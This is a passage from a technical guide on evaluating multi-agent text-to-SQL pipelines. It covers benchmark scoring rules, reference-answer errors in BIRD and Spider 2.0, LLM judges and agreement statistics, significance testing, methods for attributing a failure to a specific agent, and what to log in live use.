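Researchers also treat extra columns differently. *LLM-Driven Data Generation and a Novel Soft Metric for Evaluating Text-to-SQL* (2025) describes a strict method that first requires the same number of rows and columns, then pairs columns with identical contents, so a single extra column makes an answer fail. *Both Ends Count! Just How Good are LLM Agents at "Text-to-Big SQL"?* (2026) accepts extra columns as valid, because an experienced user can delete them, but deducts for the cost of processing them. *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Natural Language Access to Industrial Smart Meter Data* (2026) applies three increasingly loose comparisons, and the gaps between the three scores show how many failures come only from column order or harmless additions.

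Pairing columns by content can miss mislabeled columns. Suppose a query counts the shop's completed and cancelled orders but swaps the two labels. The columns still contain 3 and 1, so a program that ignores column names accepts the result.

Some measures give partial credit. *SQLMorph* (2026) calculates precision, the share of returned cells that are right, and recall, the share of the reference's cells that the query found. If November's customers are Ana and Ben, a result of Ana, Ben and Cara has a precision of 2/3 and a recall of 1, which suggests a missing filter. A result of Ana alone has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/2, which suggests an unnecessary filter. These measures can't give partial credit when the answer is a single number, because a result of 3 doesn't match a reference of 2 at all. *A Text-to-SQL Benchmark for Official Statistics* (2026) therefore also scores whether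 a query retrieves the right quantity and applies the right filters. The shop query that counts orders instead of customers has the right date filter but the wrong quantity.

### Wrong queries that match by luck

If the shop counts cancelled orders, the right answer to the question about last month's customers is 2. The query that covers the past 30 days and leaves out cancelled orders also returns 2, but only by coincidence. Running that query and the reference query on altered copies of the table can reveal the difference.

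| Copy of the orders table | Reference query | Wrong query |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 2 | 2 |
| Ana's second order moved to 20 November | 2 | 2 |
| Ben's order completed instead of cancelled | 2 | 3 |
| New customer Dan, with a completed order on 4 December | 2 | 3 |

Moving Ana's order doesn't help, because both queries still count Ana. A change is useful only if it affects rows that the two queries treat differently. A builder can prepare a few copies of the database by hand, with cancelled orders, customers who order twice, missing values and dates on either side of each boundary.

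SpotIt automates the search by translating both queries into logical conditions. A solver then looks for a small database, with at most five rows per table, on which the two queries return different results, and SpotIt runs both queries on that database to confirm the difference. Klopfenstein and colleagues applied it to the output of ten text-to-SQL systems on BIRD's development questions, checking only queries that had passed BIRD's own test. The systems' accuracy fell by 9.8 to 13.5 percentage points. The leading system dropped from 71.3% to 58.8%, which moved it to third place.

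Most of that loss probably came from faulty reference queries and ambiguous questions rather than from the systems' errors. When the researchers examined 50 of the leading system's mismatches, they found that the reference query was wrong in more than half, the system's query was wrong in 26%, and the question was ambiguous in 10%. In one ambiguous case, about male patients with Behcet disease, the reference query counts examinations and the generated query counts patients, but both happen to return 2 on BIRD's data.

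When every system disagrees with a reference query, that is an especially useful sign that the reference may be wrong. SpotIt found 36 questions on which all ten systems passed BIRD's test with queries that differed from the reference. The researchers judged the reference faulty in 31 cases, the question ambiguous in three and the generated queries wrong in two.

Two queries that return the same results on every five-row table may still differ on larger ones. SpotIt could also analyse only 51% to 61% of the queries it received from the harder Spider 2.0 benchmark.

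### Errors in the reference answers

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, measured how often the reference SQL is wrong. They audited 498 questions in Mini-Dev, a selection from BIRD's development set, and the 121 questions with public reference SQL in Spider 2.0-Snow, a version of Spider 2.0 that runs on the Snowflake cloud database.

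An agent built on OpenAI's o3 model tested each reference by running queries on the database, then wrote a report. Two researchers independently reviewed every example the agent flagged, and the whole team discussed disagreements. The researchers then searched for the same mistakes in other questions about the same databases. For BIRD, they also included 161 faulty examples from an earlier audit by the company Arcwise.

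They found errors in 263 of the BIRD examples (52.8%) and 76 of the Spider examples (62.8%). The table gives the percentage of these faulty examples with each type of error. Some have more than one.

| Type of error | Example | BIRD Mini-Dev | Spider 2.0-Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| The SQL doesn't match the question | The question excludes the boundary values, but the SQL includes them | 29 | 49 |
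| The SQL misuses the data or schema | An event has several budget rows, but the SQL doesn't add them up | 58 | 58 |
| The domain knowledge is wrong | "K-12" means grades 1 to 12, without kindergarten | 11 | 12 |
| The question is ambiguous | "Doctor's diagnosis" could refer to columns in two tables | 30 | 24 |

These rates don't mean that half of all marks on BIRD are wrong. A system can match the reference on an ambiguous question by choosing the same reading. Some errors are in the hints that BIRD gives the model, such as a formula that calculates a patient's age by subtracting calendar years. A model that follows such a hint still matches the reference. But reviewers mainly checked the flagged examples and similar ones, so they may have missed other errors.

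To measure the effect on scores, the researchers took 100 random questions from BIRD's full development set and corrected 48 of them. They changed the SQL in 41 cases, the question in 19 and the hint in 17. In six cases they also added or changed data so that wrong queries would no longer return the correct result. One question asked which driver in the French Grand Prix had the slowest time on the third lap. The reference query sorted lap times as text, which puts "11:00" before "2:00", but it still returned the right answer on the original data.

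Sixteen systems then answered both versions of the 100 questions. Twelve scored higher after the corrections and four scored lower. CHESS gained the most, rising from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first. In 12 cases, correcting only the reference SQL turned a CHESS answer from wrong to right. In five of those, the old reference had left DISTINCT out of a count. MAC-SQL climbed from 14th to fifth, while OpenSearch-SQL fell from second to 11th. The rank correlation between the old and new orderings was only 0.32, where 1 would mean the same order.

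With only 100 questions, a single answer changes a score by one point and can move a system past several close competitors, so a system's exact rank means little. But the gain for CHESS is too large to dismiss, and someone choosing a system from the old ranking could easily have overlooked it.

### Corrected releases and current scores

The audit describes older versions of both benchmarks. BIRD's developers had already revised Mini-Dev in July 2025 (birdsql, *BIRD-SQL Mini-Dev*), and in November 2025 they released a new development set with corrected questions, hints and SQL. xia01ongLi (2025) announced that release and plans for a setting in which systems can ask for clarification. Spider 2.0's developers updated their reference queries in October 2025, after Jin and colleagues had taken their copy. Jin and colleagues also released two corrected versions of Mini-Dev, one that fixes only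 the SQL and one that also clarifies the questions. Anyone who quotes a BIRD score should therefore name the release.

In June 2026, Google's Gemini-SQL2 scored 80.04% on BIRD, compared with about 72.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 70.9% for Claude Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin*. BIRD's developers put the human score at 92.96%.

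XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0* leaderboard shows that the best score on Spider 2.0-Snow at the end of May 2026 was 90.31, by a system called Native mini. That is surprisingly high if many of the references are faulty. The October update may explain part of it. XLANG Lab has also published the expected results for all 547 questions, so developers can tune their systems to reproduce them, including any errors. Emergence AI's *Spider2 Under the Microscope* also describes questions about data that have since disappeared or changed, so a correct query no longer returns the stored answer.

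Scores are much lower when the system has to resolve an unclear request in conversation. On *BIRD-INTERACT* (Huo, 2026), GPT-5 completed 8.67% of tasks when the conversation followed a set protocol and 17.00% when the model chose its own actions. Newer models may do considerably better.

### Using a model as the judge

Exact comparison rejects some good answers. In the Chicago experiments, 2,824 of 3,840 responses matched the reference exactly. A model judge then accepted 459 of the 676 responses whose queries ran but returned results that didn't match, which raised accuracy from 73.5% to 85.5%. The differences it excused included an extra column and weekday names in place of numbers. Rao and colleagues didn't check the judge's decisions by hand, so the size of the true gain is unknown.

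Judges can also work without a reference. Live questions come without reference SQL, as *Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of SQL Accuracy in Production Text-to-SQL Systems* (2026) points out, so a team can't use exact comparison on them unless someone writes the reference SQL first.

Before relying on a judge, a team should compare its verdicts with people's. Simple agreement can mislead. If 90% of answers are right, a judge that accepts everything agrees with people 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

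κ = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The judge that accepts everything has a kappa of 0, and perfect agreement gives 1.

Bogdanov and colleagues report over 97% agreement between people and their GPT-4o judge. If about two thirds of the answers were right, as in their main finance test, that level of agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.93. But their judge had an easy task because it could compare each result with the correct one.

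A judge without a reference did much worse. Liu, Wu and Fang (2026), in *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline*, studied a system that writes test questions and SQL for a table of telephone customers. GPT-4o-mini made the final check, using the schema, the question, the SQL and the first ten rows of the result. Analysts noticed that it rejected good queries for poor reasons. Two of the researchers then labelled 234 examples, most of which the judge had flagged, and another 200 chosen at random.

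| Judge | Kappa, mostly flagged examples | Kappa, random examples | Cost per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.04 | 0.42 | $0.40 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.63 | 0.67 | $1.30 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.72 | 0.94 | $0.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.71 | 0.93 | $30 |

On the mostly flagged examples, GPT-4o-mini rejected 77% of the good queries. About two thirds of these mistakes came from one column, which contains grades from A to E and the code "z", all valid. When the result contained an E or a z, the judge treated only A to D as valid and rejected the SQL for including the others. Hiding the result rows raised its kappa to 0.37, but the judge then missed 60% of the bad queries, up from 14%. Replacing the model worked better than rewriting its prompt.

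Adding more judges helped only when all of them were good. When GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.4-mini disagreed, GPT-5.4-mini was right 142 times out of 154, so combining the two made the verdicts worse. The three stronger judges all agreed on 89.7% of the examples, with a kappa of 0.79 on those. A majority vote on every example gave a kappa of only 0.73, so most of the improvement came from leaving the other tenth to people.

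The same four judges flagged 65 of the 106 reference queries in BIRD's financial questions. The researchers classed 27 of these as faulty references, 16 as ambiguous questions and 22 as false alarms. An independent reviewer confirmed 23 of the 27. Judges can therefore help a team check its references, as long as a person makes the final decision.

A judge's mistakes also distort comparisons between versions. Let a be the true accuracy, s the share of right answers that the judge accepts and w the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then

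measured accuracy = as + (1 − a)w

Suppose s is 95% and w is 20%. A pipeline that is right 80% of the time also scores 80%, because the two kinds of mistake cancel out. If a new version is right 90% of the time, it scores only 87.5%, so a 10-point gain looks like 7.5 points.

### Testing conversations with a simulated user

A fixed list of questions can't test whether a pipeline asks for missing details. Lee, Chay and colleagues built EHR-ChatQA to test this with 366 tasks on two hospital databases. A Gemini model plays a user who starts with a vague request and reveals the details gradually. In 286 tasks the user adds conditions, and in the other 80 the user's next request depends on what the agent finds. A program compares the final result or answer with the reference.

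The simulated user also makes mistakes, and without a check the agent would be marked down for lacking information it never received. A second Gemini model, the validator, reads each finished conversation and triggers a rerun if the user broke its instructions. Of the errors that led to reruns, 41.8% were conditions the user left out and 19.5% were conversations it ended too early.

The validator also wrongly rejected 10 of the 100 conversations that Lee and colleagues checked by hand, and it missed a user's mistake in nine. They report that none of those nine mistakes made a task invalid. The validator can see the reference SQL, and it sometimes rejected users for natural wording that was less specific than the SQL. Discarding those conversations probably leaves the agent with slightly easier ones, although Lee and colleagues argue that wrong rejections don't affect the scores because they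 only cause a rerun.

Each agent attempted every task five times. OpenAI's o4-mini, an old model by late-2026 standards, succeeded in 81.3% of attempts at the tasks with added conditions. It solved 96.5% of these tasks at least once but only 57.7% all five times. In the other group, it solved 66.2% of tasks at least once and 7.5% all five times. A single run would therefore not show which tasks the agent solves reliably. Lee and colleagues attribute the variation to the simulated user's wording, because the agent ran at the setting that minimises randomness. In most of the inconsistent failures they examined, small changes in wording led to faulty SQL, often because the agent lost an earlier condition.

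### A test set for one's own database

Public benchmarks don't measure how well a pipeline handles a company's own tables and users. The company's test set should cover everything users ask for, including requests the pipeline should decline or clarify.

| Kind of request | Example | The pipeline passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable | How many different customers ordered in November 2026, including cancelled orders? | Its result matches the reference on every copy of the data |
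| Ambiguous | How many customers ordered last month? | It asks which reading the user means, or gives both and labels them |
| Unanswerable | What is Ana's email address? | It declines and explains what is missing |
| Write | Delete Ben's cancelled order | That row disappears and nothing else changes |

A separate check should compare any number in the written answer with the query result. To score a write, the program should run it on a disposable copy of the database and compare the whole copy before and after. A read-only pipeline passes the write test if it refuses to make the change.

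The builder should report scores for answerable and unanswerable questions separately, as Saxer and colleagues do, because a combined score can hide the fact that a pipeline answers every question, even the unanswerable ones. For a single overall figure, the builder can use a score that rewards abstention if the mix of questions resembles live use.

Two people should write each reference query independently, working only from the question and the data documentation. If their results differ, one of them has made a mistake or the question is ambiguous. They can then correct the query, reword the question or move it to the ambiguous group. A reviewing agent can help. On BIRD, the one Jin and colleagues built cost $0.44 per question, but 17% of its flags were false, so a person needs to review its proposals.

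The data and the date should stay fixed. The shop's reference for "last month" is right only if the pipeline treats 6 December 2026 as today. EHR-ChatQA fixes the current time for the same reason. It also renames all tables and columns, because leading models had often learned the original schemas in training. They are less likely to have learned a company's private schema.

The prompt-improvement agent must never have access to the final test questions, their results or the pipeline's failures on them. Worked examples in the validator's and generator's prompts must not come from the test questions either. All rewordings of a question should go in the same set, either development or test, because tuning prompts on one version is nearly the same as tuning them on another. In *BIRD Obfuscation*, a dataset derived from BIRD, removing 127 duplicates cut the share of test questions that overlapped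 with other parts of the data from 3.6% to 0.22%. Once people have used a test question to fix the pipeline, they should move it to the development set and replace it with a new one.

### Deciding whether a new version is better

A score on a sample of questions is only an estimate. For accuracy p on n independent questions, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

At 80% accuracy, the margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points with 500 questions, 8 with 100 and 11 with 50. A group of 50 unanswerable questions can therefore show only large changes in accuracy.

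Two versions should answer the same questions, so that differences in difficulty don't affect the comparison. Suppose a new version fixes 30 of 500 questions and breaks 18. Accuracy rises by 12/500, or 2.4 points. McNemar's test uses only the questions on which the versions differ:

z = (30 − 18) / √(30 + 18) = 1.73

This corresponds to a p-value of about 0.08, which means that if the two versions were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 8% of the time. The 95% interval for the gain runs from about −0.3 to 5.1 points, so the new version may be no better or much better. A version that fixed 12 questions and broke none would gain the same 2.4 points with a z of 3.46, which is strong evidence of improvement.

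If the true rates of fixes and breakages match those in the first example, the builder needs about 1,300 questions for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Liu, Wu and Fang had a similar problem when they compared Qwen and Claude Opus as judges on 96 examples where the two disagreed. Qwen was right on 57 and Claude Opus on 39 (p = 0.082). They called the comparison inconclusive and chose Qwen for routine use because it cost about 1/300 as much.

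Repeat runs show how much of the difference between the versions comes from the models' randomness. Between two runs of the old version, a dozen questions might also go from wrong to right and another dozen from right to wrong, in which case many of the 18 breakages may not come from the new version. But five runs on 100 questions don't amount to 500 independent questions, because a question that is hard in one run tends to be hard in the others. The builder should average each question's results over the runs, then use a bootstrap to calculate a confidence interval. A program draws 100 questions at random from the 100, allowing repeats, and calculates the average difference between the versions. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the differences form the interval.

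Testing more versions also makes a false alarm more likely. If a builder tests 20 changes that have no effect, each with a 5% chance of appearing to have one, about one will. The builder should use the development questions to choose a version and test only that version on the hidden questions.

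## Finding the agent that caused a failure

A test set shows how often a pipeline gives wrong answers, but not which agent to fix. Failure attribution is the task of working that out from the trace of a failed run. It usually means identifying the responsible agent and the decisive step, where that agent made the mistake that caused the failure.

### Three agents to blame for one wrong answer

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave the definition that most later work uses. Let Z(τ) be 1 if the run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Replace one agent's mistaken action with a correct one, and call the resulting run τ′. The mistake is decisive if

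Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0

If several steps pass this test, the earliest counts as the cause. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adopts this rule because the benchmark's labels follow it, so the rule is a convention. Zhang and colleagues assume that the later agents act correctly after the correction, while the 2026 paper allows for new mistakes in the rest of the run.

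Suppose the shop counts cancelled orders, so that the right answer to "How many customers ordered last month?" is 2. A failed run has this trace:

| Step | Agent | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Input validator | The database can answer the question |
| 2 | Rewriter | "How many orders did the shop receive in November 2026?" |
| 3 | Generator | A query that counts November's rows |
| 4 | SQL checker | Accepted |
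| 5 | Database agent | 3 |
| 6 | Answer writer | "Three customers ordered last month." |

The generator received only the rewrite, while the checker received the SQL and the user's original question. Correcting any one of the rewrite, the SQL or the checker's verdict could have prevented the wrong answer. The answer writer, which ran last, received a result of 3 and had no way to work out that the correct answer was 2, so the failure could not have been fixed at that step.

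The builder replays the run ten times with each correction, as described earlier for measuring an agent's effect. In these invented results, the answer is right nine times with the correct rewrite, ten times with the correct SQL, seven times when the checker rejects the query, and never without a correction. Three reasonable definitions now blame three different agents:

| Definition of the cause | Agent blamed | Fix it suggests |
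|---|---|---|
| The earliest step whose correction would have saved the run | Rewriter | Tell it to keep the thing being counted |
| The step whose correction helps most often | Generator | Give it the original question |
| The last step that could have stopped the error | SQL checker | Have it compare what the SQL counts with what the user asked for |

Each definition has a bias. The earliest-step rule tends to place the fault with agents at the start of the pipeline. Judging by the size of the effect tends to place it with late steps, because fewer things can go wrong after them, and here the fault falls on a generator that translated its input faithfully. Under the third definition, the checker is at fault for every error it misses, even if it catches 95% of all errors. A builder should therefore choose a definition before counting failures and keep to it when comparing versions.

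### Sorting failures by type

A builder also wants to know what kind of mistake an agent made, since failures of the same kind may share a fix. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents MAST, the best-known classification of failures in multi-agent systems. Expert annotators helped derive it from 150 traces, and their labels agreed closely (kappa = 0.88). The accompanying dataset has more than 1,600 labelled traces from seven agent frameworks.

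MAST has 14 failure modes in three groups. The table lists some of the modes with each mode's share of all labelled failures, and shows how each group could apply to the shop's failed run.

| Group | Some of its modes | In the shop's run |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task specification (11.8%) | The rewriter changes a question that it was told only to clarify |
| Misalignment between agents | Drifting from the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%) | No agent asks whether cancelled orders count |
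| Task verification | Incorrect verification (9.1%), stopping too early (6.2%) | The checker accepts a query that counts orders |

The run fits a failure mode in every group, so the labels alone don't identify the cause. Asking about cancelled orders wouldn't have prevented the failure, because the rewriter could still have replaced customers with orders.

Cemri and colleagues found that a model judge matched the experts' labels with 94% accuracy and a kappa of 0.77. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 74% agreement, probably because most failure modes are absent from most traces. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) reports a later check on other tasks, in which the judge's main label exactly matched a person's in 35 of 40 traces (87.5%).

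A correctly labelled mistake may still be harmless. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to failed and successful investigations by three models. Incorrect verification best distinguished the failed runs from the successful ones, but it still appeared in 50% of GPT-OSS-120B's successful runs, compared with 94% of its failed ones. For Gemini 3 Flash, it appeared in 14% of successful runs and 66% of failed ones. Builders can see which mistakes are associated with failure by labelling some successful runs too.

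### Failure types in data agents

MAST covers multi-agent systems in general. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (Ma, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) presents a classification for agents that query databases. Its Data Agent Benchmark has 104 questions, each requiring data from at least two databases. The best of three agents, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex software, answered correctly in 57% of attempts.

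Two of the researchers read 30 failed traces and defined five failure modes. An agent can give up before planning, make a plan that can't work, choose the wrong data, carry out a good plan badly, or hit a runtime error. For example, it is a planning error to average each book's average rating when the question calls for the average of all reviews. It is an implementation error to extract a publication year with a text pattern that also matches part of an ISBN.

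GPT-5 labelled 196 failed traces. Among runs that finished with a wrong answer, it attributed 57% of failures to the implementation, 31% to the plan and 11% to the choice of data. One researcher also labelled 30 traces by hand. These labels fully matched GPT-5's in 20 cases (67%), partly matched in three and disagreed in seven.

When GPT-5.4 relabelled the traces, the shares were 44% for implementation, 42% for planning and 13% for data. Ma and colleagues note that the order stayed the same, but the gap between the top two shrank from 26 points to 2. Kappa between the judges was only 0.42 to 0.46 for these three modes. The finding that agents usually choose the right data looks solid because both judges agree on it. A team deciding whether to improve planning or implementation first can't learn much from either judge's labels.

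These two modes are hard to tell apart because they can produce the same SQL. In the shop's query, the agent may have planned to count customers and left out DISTINCT, which is an implementation error, or it may have planned to count orders, which is a planning error. A judge can tell which error occurred only if the trace records the plan.

Judges can also be wrong about whether a run failed. *MAESTRO* (2026) describes a judge that may count a failed run as a success because the right answer appears somewhere in the trace, even though the system didn't return it. Several judges given the same inputs and definitions still disagreed about the detailed cause of failure.

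People who read traces without preset categories find related problems. For *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, Roig (2025) read 900 traces from three models, including 270 from SQL tasks. In one of the four recurring patterns, models guessed a schema instead of inspecting it. In another, they replaced something they couldn't find with a plausible substitute.

### When agents fail to correct one another

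*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) sorts failures into six broad categories: reasoning, communication, reaching consensus, recovering from mistakes, coordination, and use of tools or evidence. The classification is based on 3,211 failed debates, in which several models exchanged answers over at least two rounds. A debate can receive several labels because its failure may have several causes.

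To test the categories, three annotators described the errors in 200 failed debates before seeing the classification. About 93% of those errors fitted one of its detailed labels. The automatic labels matched the final human ones well, with an F1 of 0.91 for broad categories and 0.84 for detailed ones.

The researchers compared the failed debates with 500 successful ones, using a labelling prompt that didn't reveal the outcome. At least one error appeared in 91% of the successful debates. Reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, at 35%. A wrong framing of the question persisted through 60% of the failed debates but only 8% of the successful ones, and the agents agreed too early in 71% of the failed debates and 20% of the successful ones.

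These were debates, mostly between small or older models, and agents in a text-to-SQL pipeline rarely argue over one answer. But in the shop's failure, too, no later agent corrected a wrong framing. If the same pattern holds in pipelines, reducing initial mistakes will help less than giving later agents the information they need to notice them.

### Four ways to search a trace

Zhang and colleagues tested three ways for a model to find the decisive step. On the shop's trace, they would work like this:

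- **All at once:** the model reads the question and all six steps, then names an agent and a step. It can compare the rewrite with everything that followed, but in a long trace it may lose track of where things happened.
- **Step by step:** the model reads one more step at a time and stops at the first mistake it sees. It might stop at step 1, because the validator accepted a question with an open choice about cancelled orders, even though that didn't cause the wrong count.
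- **Bisection:** the model decides which half of the trace contains the mistake, then repeats this with the chosen half. Finding one step in 100 takes about seven decisions. In the shop's run, however, the rewriter erred in the first half and the checker in the second, and a wrong choice at the start can't be undone.

The fourth method is causal replay, as used on the shop's run above. It tests the definition directly, but someone has to supply the correct outputs. Replay is often practical for a text-to-SQL pipeline because the run has few steps, a read-only query can safely be rerun, and a reference result shows whether the correction worked.

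The first three methods were tested on Who&When, a dataset of 184 failures. Of these, 126 come from automatically assembled teams of agents, with traces of at most ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built general assistant, with traces of 5 to 130 steps. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the failures. Each was unsure about 15–30% of the labels, and they discussed those until they agreed.

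The table averages GPT-4o's accuracy over both kinds of system, with and without access to the right answer. The token counts are for the Magentic-One traces.

| Method | Right agent (%) | Right step (%) | Tokens per trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6 | 11.6 | none |
| All at once | 53.5 | 8.7 | 17,000 |
| Step by step | 32.1 | 14.2 | 88,000 |
| Bisection | 40.5 | 13.6 | 35,000 |

Reading the whole trace at once was the best method for naming the agent but was worse than guessing for naming the step. No method found the step much more often than chance, and step accuracy for all three was close to zero on the longest traces. On the Magentic-One traces, using the all-at-once method to choose the agent and then checking only that agent's steps raised step accuracy to 12.3% and used 149,000 tokens.

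*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that naming the right agent is easier than naming the right step, because a method can pick the wrong step but still name the right agent if that agent acts many times. In a fixed pipeline where each agent acts once, agent accuracy and step accuracy are the same. They can differ when a retry loop lets the generator write several queries.

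The methods did better across many failures than on single ones. For Magentic-One, all three correctly identified the agent that caused failures most often. A builder deciding which agent to improve first may therefore get a useful answer by combining many unreliable attributions, provided that the errors aren't consistently biased towards one agent.

### What later methods added

Newer models didn't solve the problem on their own. When Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 the whole trace at once in *DCFA*, the model found the right step in 15.9% of failures in the automatically assembled systems and 3.5% of those in Magentic-One. Their method, also called DCFA, combines a map of the trace with an imagined replay.

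In the first stage, a model lists everything that looks like a deviation and draws a graph of which steps depended on which. It links one step to another only if the first came earlier and was both necessary and sufficient for the second. The model then uses this graph to propose a decisive step.

The second stage tests that step and its neighbours in the graph. A model writes a corrected version of the trace. For each candidate step i, the program joins the corrected steps up to i to the original steps after it, and a model predicts how that run would end. The step's contribution is

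ΔS(i) = S(i) − S(i − 1)

where S(i) measures how similar the predicted outcome is to the right answer when the first i steps are correct. If no single correction would fully repair the run, DCFA blames the step whose correction helps most.

The table compares step accuracy, averaged over six models. ECHO is the strongest earlier method in the comparison.

| Method | Automatically assembled systems (%) | Magentic-One (%) |
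|---|---|---|
| All at once | 20.8 | 3.7 |
| Step by step | 27.7 | 13.5 |
| Bisection | 25.1 | 8.3 |
| ECHO | 32.3 | 16.7 |
| DCFA | 44.8 | 20.7 |

The gain on short traces is substantial. On Magentic-One, DCFA leads ECHO by about two of the 58 traces and still identifies the wrong step in nearly four out of five cases. The second stage adds 2.7 points on average but increases the time per trace from about 32 to 300 seconds.

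DCFA works only when the correct answer is known, so it suits development better than live use. It also measures success by text similarity, which is a poor guide for database answers because sentences such as "Two customers ordered" and "Three customers ordered" are very similar but give different answers. When a builder can replay the run, comparing the actual results is more reliable than having a model predict them.

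Another approach uses a second model call to check the verdict. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) describes a checker that collects lines from the trace for and against blaming the named agent and step, then decides whether the verdict is justified. Researchers have also trained models specifically to find the agent that caused a failure. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) describes one, AgenTracer, as an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on 2,500 labelled failures.

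### Is there a single root cause?

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that these scores are low partly because the benchmarks accept only one answer. For the paper, three experts independently marked every step they thought contributed to failure in 289 traces. Of the steps that anyone marked, all three experts marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%. For example, one expert might expect the agents to search the web first, while another accepts starting with code.

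Their benchmark, MP-Bench, therefore ranks steps by how many experts marked them. A model's ranking is based on how often it marks each step across three analyses of the same trace. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the steps that most experts marked are near the top of the model's ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on Magentic-One's traces and 0.79 on those from the automatically assembled systems, compared with 0.13 and 0.31 for a random ranking.

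The evidence supports a weaker claim than the conclusion of In and colleagues that models are much better at attribution than Who&When suggested. Their score gives partial credit, so it can't be compared directly with step accuracy, and a model could score well while often missing the earliest decisive step. When only one expert marked a step, the reason may be an oversight rather than a different point of view. Replaying the run with that step corrected could settle some of these disagreements by showing whether the outcome changes, but it can't settle which definition of blame to use.

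The practical advice to combine analyses from different models holds either way. One analysis from each of three models gave better rankings than three analyses from the best single model, with scores of up to 0.50 and 0.82 on the two groups of traces. The models disagreed with one another more than repeated samples from one model did. A ranked list of two or three suspects is also a good starting point for replay, because the builder needs to write only a few corrections.

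Newer benchmarks avoid disputed labels by planting the errors. *ReCast* (2026) describes one, Who&When Pro, with 12,326 failed runs. Its creators inserted an error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed, so they know which step caused the failure. However, planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, and the records can reveal where they are. *BLADE* (2026) describes removing such clues from Who&When Pro. Aegis-Bench, described in *Who Broke the System?*, averages more than two planted errors per run (24,843 in 9,533 failed runs), so many of its failures have no single planted cause.

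### From diagnosis to repair

Finding the agent that caused a failure is useful only if it leads to a fix. *AgentFixer* (Mulian, Galanti and colleagues, 2026) tested a diagnostic system on CUGA, IBM's multi-agent assistant. The system's 15 checks examine the instructions, inputs and outputs of each model call. A few are rules that look for faulty Python, strange or endlessly repeated characters, and facts that changed between input and output. The others ask a model whether, for example, an agent's instructions contradict themselves or its action matches its stated reasoning.

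In the shop's pipeline, a rule could check that the rewrite kept the word "customers", but it would also flag a harmless change to "buyers". Using a model for the check could allow "buyers", but it would sometimes wrongly allow "orders" as well.

The checks raised many flags. Mulian and colleagues report detection rates of 64–88% and say that many of the problems, especially the minor ones, didn't make a run fail. Two other tools therefore look for the root cause. One reads the model calls directly, and in one case it found a failed step in a 200-megabyte log. The other groups the flags.

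A third tool compares a failed trace with a successful one for the same task. The researchers had 26 pairs in which one model had succeeded and another had failed. In 12 of them, they judged the tool's explanation better than that of a tool that analysed only the failed trace, and in the other 14 about as good. In one task, the system had to find out whether anyone had replied to the user's question about a T-shirt's colour fading. The single-trace tool reported only that a planning agent had produced no output, while the comparison showed that the planner had looked for product reviews instead of replies.

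The same method suits the shop's failure. If another run of the question returned 2, the two traces would probably first differ in meaning at the rewrite. A builder can often get a successful trace just by running the question again or using a stronger model.

The researchers then changed CUGA's prompts. They corrected worked examples that contradicted the instructions, made variable names consistent, and tied the planner's output more closely to the required format. On 204 web tasks, the average success rate rose from 41% to 45% with GPT-4o, from 32% to 35% with Llama 4 Maverick, and from 30% to 34% with Mistral Medium. With GPT-4o, the new prompts fixed ten tasks and broke one.

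These gains are modest, and the experiment didn't include a comparison group in which people improved the prompts without the diagnostic tools. Anyone who read the prompts carefully would also have seen the need for some of the fixes, such as removing contradictory examples. Separately, the researchers found that malformed output was common, especially with the smaller models, so they changed the program to try other ways of reading an agent's output when the first one fails. They report that this reduced execution problems, and it didn't require deciding which agent was to blame.

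## Monitoring live use and carrying out an audit

Every method for tracing a failure depends on what the pipeline saved at the time. Live requests come without reference answers, so operators can't find wrong answers by comparing them with correct ones. They therefore need complete records, indirect signs of trouble, and occasional manual checks of a sample of requests.

### What to record for each request

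A good trace lets someone who has never seen a request reconstruct it. The trace of the shop's failed run, in which the rewriter replaced customers with orders, should contain the following.

| Record | In the shop's failed run |
|---|---|
| Request | The time, the user, the conversation and "How many customers ordered last month?" |
| Versions | The model behind each agent, each agent's instructions, the schema and the program code |
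| Validator's verdict | Answerable |
| Rewrite | "How many orders did the shop receive in November 2026?" |
| Generator's input | The rewrite and the names of the three columns |
| Checker's verdict | Accepted at the first attempt |
| Each database statement | The SQL, the database account that ran it, the duration and any error |
| Result | One row returned, containing 3, and no rows changed |
| Answer | "Three customers ordered last month." |

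If the pipeline had saved only the question, the SQL and the answer, an investigator could see that the query counted orders but not which agent had made the change. The pipeline should also save every attempt in a retry loop.

A hash is a short code that a program calculates from the text of the instructions, so it changes whenever anyone edits them, even if nobody updates the version number by hand. Commey recommends hashing sets of test prompts for the same reason.

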